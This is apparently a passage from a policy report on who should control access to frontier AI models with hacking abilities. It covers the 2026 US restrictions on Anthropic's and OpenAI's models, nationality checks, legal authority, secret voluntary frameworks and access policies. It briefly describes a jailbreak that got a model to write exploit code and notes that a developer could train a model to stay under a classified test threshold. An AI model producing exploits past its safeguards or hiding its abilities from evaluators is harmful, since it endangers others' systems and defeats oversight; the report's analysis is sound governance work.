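The concern turned out to be a jailbreak in which researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders were also sceptical of the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the action.

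On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone for a few more days. Treating the two differently made some sense because the government knew who had Mythos.

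On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is vaguer. It says the company limited the preview, at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", so it is unclear whether officials chose the customers or could only object to them. The general release followed on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director had been involved in the approval.

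Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by changing its safeguards and promising closer cooperation. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 30 June that exports of the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned the next day, but on 9 July Quartz reported that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American organisations. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government on wider access, so officials kept some influence over who could use the model after the order ended.

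### Nationality as a condition

A request to a model doesn't show the user's nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, so a French engineer in Texas looks the same as an American colleague at the next desk. Business accounts make nationality harder to check because the developer has usually verified the company but not its staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

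Suppose six of a security firm's 40 engineers are foreign nationals. To comply with a rule like the June directive, the firm would have to give the other 34 separate logins and stop them from running requests for their six colleagues. This is the same lending problem, except that these colleagues work on the same projects and have strong reasons to help each other.

The best argument for using nationality to decide access is that a foreign intelligence service may be able to compel its own citizens to cooperate. But nationality is worse evidence of a person's intentions than a licence or a reference. Restricting access by nationality excludes many honest people, and a hostile service can still recruit citizens of the country imposing the restriction. Within two weeks, the government's second letter let the trusted partners' foreign employees use Mythos 5, so access at those organisations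 depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality.

### The legal basis

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters usually concern particular buyers, such as buyers of chips in China. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners everywhere.

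Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

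Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department doesn't have that power yet. The military intelligence rule also names specific countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

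A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never rule on that argument. That leaves other developers unsure whether they could receive a similar directive.

### A voluntary framework that outsiders cannot read

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), with a much less strict procedure. The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government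 to choose those partners. The order states that its section on this procedure cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

Officials completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but they did not publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported that, according to people briefed on its contents, the framework covered only closed models and did not clearly define which of them counted as state of the art or as a national security risk. The framework also stated that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could.

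*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were also unhappy. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the text. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to stay just under the threshold. It is harder to see why the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret.

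A second voluntary agreement followed on 29 September, when six large companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves".

### Restricting the deployer's choice of model

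The June restrictions limited whom developers could serve. In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China proposed limiting which models deployers may use. Their joint report, presented under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

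The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. But they worry that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. As a warning, they cite the Chinese telecoms equipment that rural American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Removing it later took years and billions of dollars.

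The proposal uses the government's power as a customer and puts no duty on the Chinese developers, who are mostly beyond its reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a procurement ban is possible, for agencies and for companies that serve them, but that nobody can ban open Chinese models altogether. (He was speaking to CNBC, in an article excerpted by Slashdot.)

This condition also concerns nationality, but the developer's. A rule of this kind ignores what the deployer does with the model, so it would treat an inventory tool and a system for finding software flaws the same way if both were part of a federal contract. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whether Qwen is still Chinese after an American company has fine-tuned it. The European Commission uses a one-third test to settle a similar question about responsibility, and hardly any fine-tuned model would meet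 it.

### What developers know

One argument for letting the developer decide is that it trained the model and has seen how it fails and how people try to misuse it. The developer can also tighten a filter within days, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI argued that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

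A developer may know its model well and still favour some customers over others. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, warns that when developers choose by unclear criteria, the organisations left out can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. An approved company may also gain an advantage over a competitor that is just as trustworthy. Sometimes the developer competes with the companies that want access. Anthropic sells a security scanner that runs on Mythos, and by default it forbids other security companies to build Mythos into their products. It has a plausible safety reason for this rule, but the rule also helps its business.

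A more general objection is that strict access policies concentrate power. A developer can use the capabilities it withholds from the public without applying to its own verification programme, so strict policies widen the gap between what a few companies can do and what everyone else can. A policy that covers only customers does not address this. An outside audit of the developer's own use of its restricted models would help.

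Nor do developers know everything about their models. It was Amazon's researchers who found the way around Fable's safeguards.

### Elections and intelligence reports

If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers. They are voters, though, so a government has a better claim than the developer to decide for them. A government can also bind every developer at once, and it may have intelligence about who is planning attacks.

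Anthropic accepts much of this. While protesting against the directive, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, criticised the restrictions because officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Both objected to how the government decided, and neither denied that it should have a role.

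In June, the government imposed controls within three days of the models' release, then took 18 days to withdraw them, even though many other models could reproduce the finding behind them. People often fear that governments will act too slowly, but a hasty order is also harmful when there is no quick way to correct it.

Favouritism is the more serious worry. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports that some people therefore suspected the government of targeting Anthropic in June. The suspicion is unproven, but the government published no reasons that could have dispelled it. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial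 interest in decisions about OpenAI's rivals.

Foreign deployers have no say in these decisions. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that users in allied countries lost a leading model overnight and predicts that such episodes will strengthen the push for national models. It also warns that a developer negotiating alone with the government has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models under a published law. Companies can read that law in advance, but these powers are for inspecting models and don't settle who should be allowed to use them.

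### The deployer's own risk

A hospital knows its patients and staff better than OpenAI or the Commerce Department does, and it will face the lawsuit if its software harms someone. It also suffers when a supplier disappears. Deployers that had built on Fable 5 lost it without notice because of a dispute they had no part in. Supporters of open-weight models conclude that deployers should hold the weights themselves. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta's Llama models in 2024, saying that companies did not want to depend on a closed vendor that could change its terms.

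This works well when the deployer bears most of the harm from its own mistakes. It works badly when strangers do. Suppose a small firm with $2 million in assets wants to use an AI agent that saves it $100,000 a year. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to other people's systems. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20,000. It will use the agent even if the courts hold it liable for everything. (All these figures are invented.)

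Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem for honest firms, because an insurer would charge for the risk or ask for better controls. It would do nothing about someone who wants to cause the damage.

### Professional bodies and independent vetters

A body independent of both developers and politicians could make the decision. Professional bodies already judge whether people are fit to practise, and can withdraw a licence. Feldman and colleagues want universities to vouch for biologists, and Carter and Butchello want shared platforms to vet users for many developers. An applicant would then deal with one vetter instead of many companies, and a rejection would not depend on any company's sales strategy.

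Professional bodies have interests too. A medical board may be right that a prescribing program is unsafe, but its members also compete with the program. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot but had no power to end it. For a profession's advice to carry more weight, a law or a developer's own rules will have to give it a formal role.

A vetter also needs to understand what it is giving people access to. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that the industry agree on common terms and access tiers for outside evaluators. "Access" may now mean an ordinary account at one company and a version of the model without safeguards at another. Google supported the paper's project, and developers would probably also pay for most vetting services. A vetter that depends on a developer's fees has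 a reason to agree with that developer, as financial auditors do with their clients.

### Writing the rule and picking the names

The four candidates can share the decision. In the access control systems that Hu and colleagues describe, one organisation can write a rule while others confirm the relevant attributes and enforce the rule. Similarly, a legislature could require checks for tools that develop working exploits, a professional body could confirm that an applicant is a qualified tester, the developer could run the filters, and the applicant's employer could decide which staff need access.

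Most of the complaints about June concern the government choosing individual customers. A law requiring every seller of such tools to verify a tester's qualifications would be much harder to use for or against a particular company. Developers would keep the technical decisions they are best placed to make, but would lose some freedom to turn away a qualified competitor. Someone would still need to hear complaints from people who meet the conditions but are refused.

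### Responsible Access Policies

Kembery and Reed (2024) called developers' decisions about access ad hoc and opaque, and proposed that each company publish a Responsible Access Policy. The company would test what its model can do under different types of access, assess the risks of different groups of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access.

For example, a developer might test a model with its usual filters, with the filters relaxed, and after fine-tuning. If the model writes working exploits only when the filters are relaxed or after fine-tuning, the developer could offer the filtered version to everyone, offer relaxed filters to verified testers, and let nobody fine-tune the model. Its policy would also list what would change these rules, such as a new jailbreak or evidence that approved testers had misused the model. If the developer later let a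 favoured customer fine-tune the model, outsiders could see that it had broken its own rule.

Testing each type of access separately is worthwhile because the results can differ greatly, as they did between Daybreak Blue and Red in OpenAI's completion-rate test. A single risk rating for "GPT-5.6" would be of very little use to a reader.

Committing to conditions in advance also has drawbacks. Published conditions help a malicious applicant prepare, and a developer that discovers a new danger may need to act before it can revise the policy. An emergency clause could let the developer suspend access immediately, but the suspension should expire unless the developer explains it within, say, two weeks.

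Other proposals concern what happens after a refusal. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends appeals processes with a fast track for researchers, whose work may require them to trigger a model's safeguards on purpose. It also recommends safe harbours, which protect people who look for flaws in good faith. An appeal is most useful if someone other than the original reviewer decides it and the applicant knows why they were refused. Applicants who aren't given a reason have to guess which document to send next time.

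For emergencies like the one in June, Anthropic and its partners proposed a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it requires, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same thing. A shared scale could have given the government and the company specific criteria to argue about. But the companies drafting it would also be judged by it, so someone independent should do the scoring.

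### How far current programmes meet these demands

| Demand | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | US government's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Clear for individuals, looser for organisations | Mostly, with lists of evidence | No; the threshold is classified |
| Tests by type of access | Some results for security requests | Published tests mainly cover the public model's safeguards | Classified |
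| Advance commitments | No guarantee of approval | Target times for decisions, but withdrawal at its "sole discretion" | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Reasons and appeals | Neither for failed identity checks, as of August | New application after seven days | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Outside audit | Auditor due by 31 December | Auditor due by 31 December | Framework unpublished |

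Anthropic's programme comes closest to offering an appeal because it allows a second application, but this is a weak substitute, since the same company decides both times. OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its models behave at each level of access.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies in the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with standards for their internal controls and board reviews to follow in January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports the deadline. An auditor who monitors model safety might never look at a rejected application. To check for favouritism, the auditor would need to compare similar applicants, using a sample of approvals and refusals with the reasons for each. The announced plans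 don't seem to require this.

### The months before open models catch up

These access restrictions apply to closed models, and comparable open-weight models tend to come out later. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites a January estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023. The estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* cites an older House Select Committee report that put the American lead closer to three months than to the often-quoted 18.

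These figures describe general ability, and the delay for a particular capability can be quite different. RUSI's analysis found that some open models were close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, but that closed models were still better at the most advanced reasoning about exploits. For the task in Amazon's report, there was no delay, because an open model could already do it. A restriction is hard to justify in a case like that, whoever imposes it.

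A seven-month delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose an open model will match a new closed one in 210 days. If the government reviews the closed model for the first 30 days and a penetration-testing firm then waits 14 days for approval, the firm has 166 days to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equivalent model. An honest firm that fails the check gets none of that time. Slow reviews and mistaken refusals therefore reduce the head start that the policy is meant to give defenders.

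The restrictions may also lengthen the delay. The House report argues that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, keeping a model from the public also keeps it from those who would copy it. The restrictions make little difference to the delay if Chinese developers would have reached the same level by themselves.

How much the extra months help depends on the field. Software companies can fix a flaw, and attackers with a new model cannot exploit it once customers have installed the fix. The human body has no equivalent fix, and seven months is little time to develop and stockpile a vaccine, so a delay protects people much less in biology unless the developers of open models also leave out the dangerous knowledge. The delay matters least for age limits, because most teenagers use whatever chatbot is popular and will not set up a downloaded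 model to avoid a restriction.

The two kinds of government restriction could together limit which models American security firms can use. A firm whose application OpenAI or Anthropic has rejected can now use a Chinese open-weight model instead. If Congress adopted the House chairs' recommendation, the firm could not do so on a federal contract. A committee aide told CNBC in July that the investigation was also considering whether defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. The report proposes building American open-weight models, which would give those firms another option but would also be available to anyone the verification programmes had rejected.
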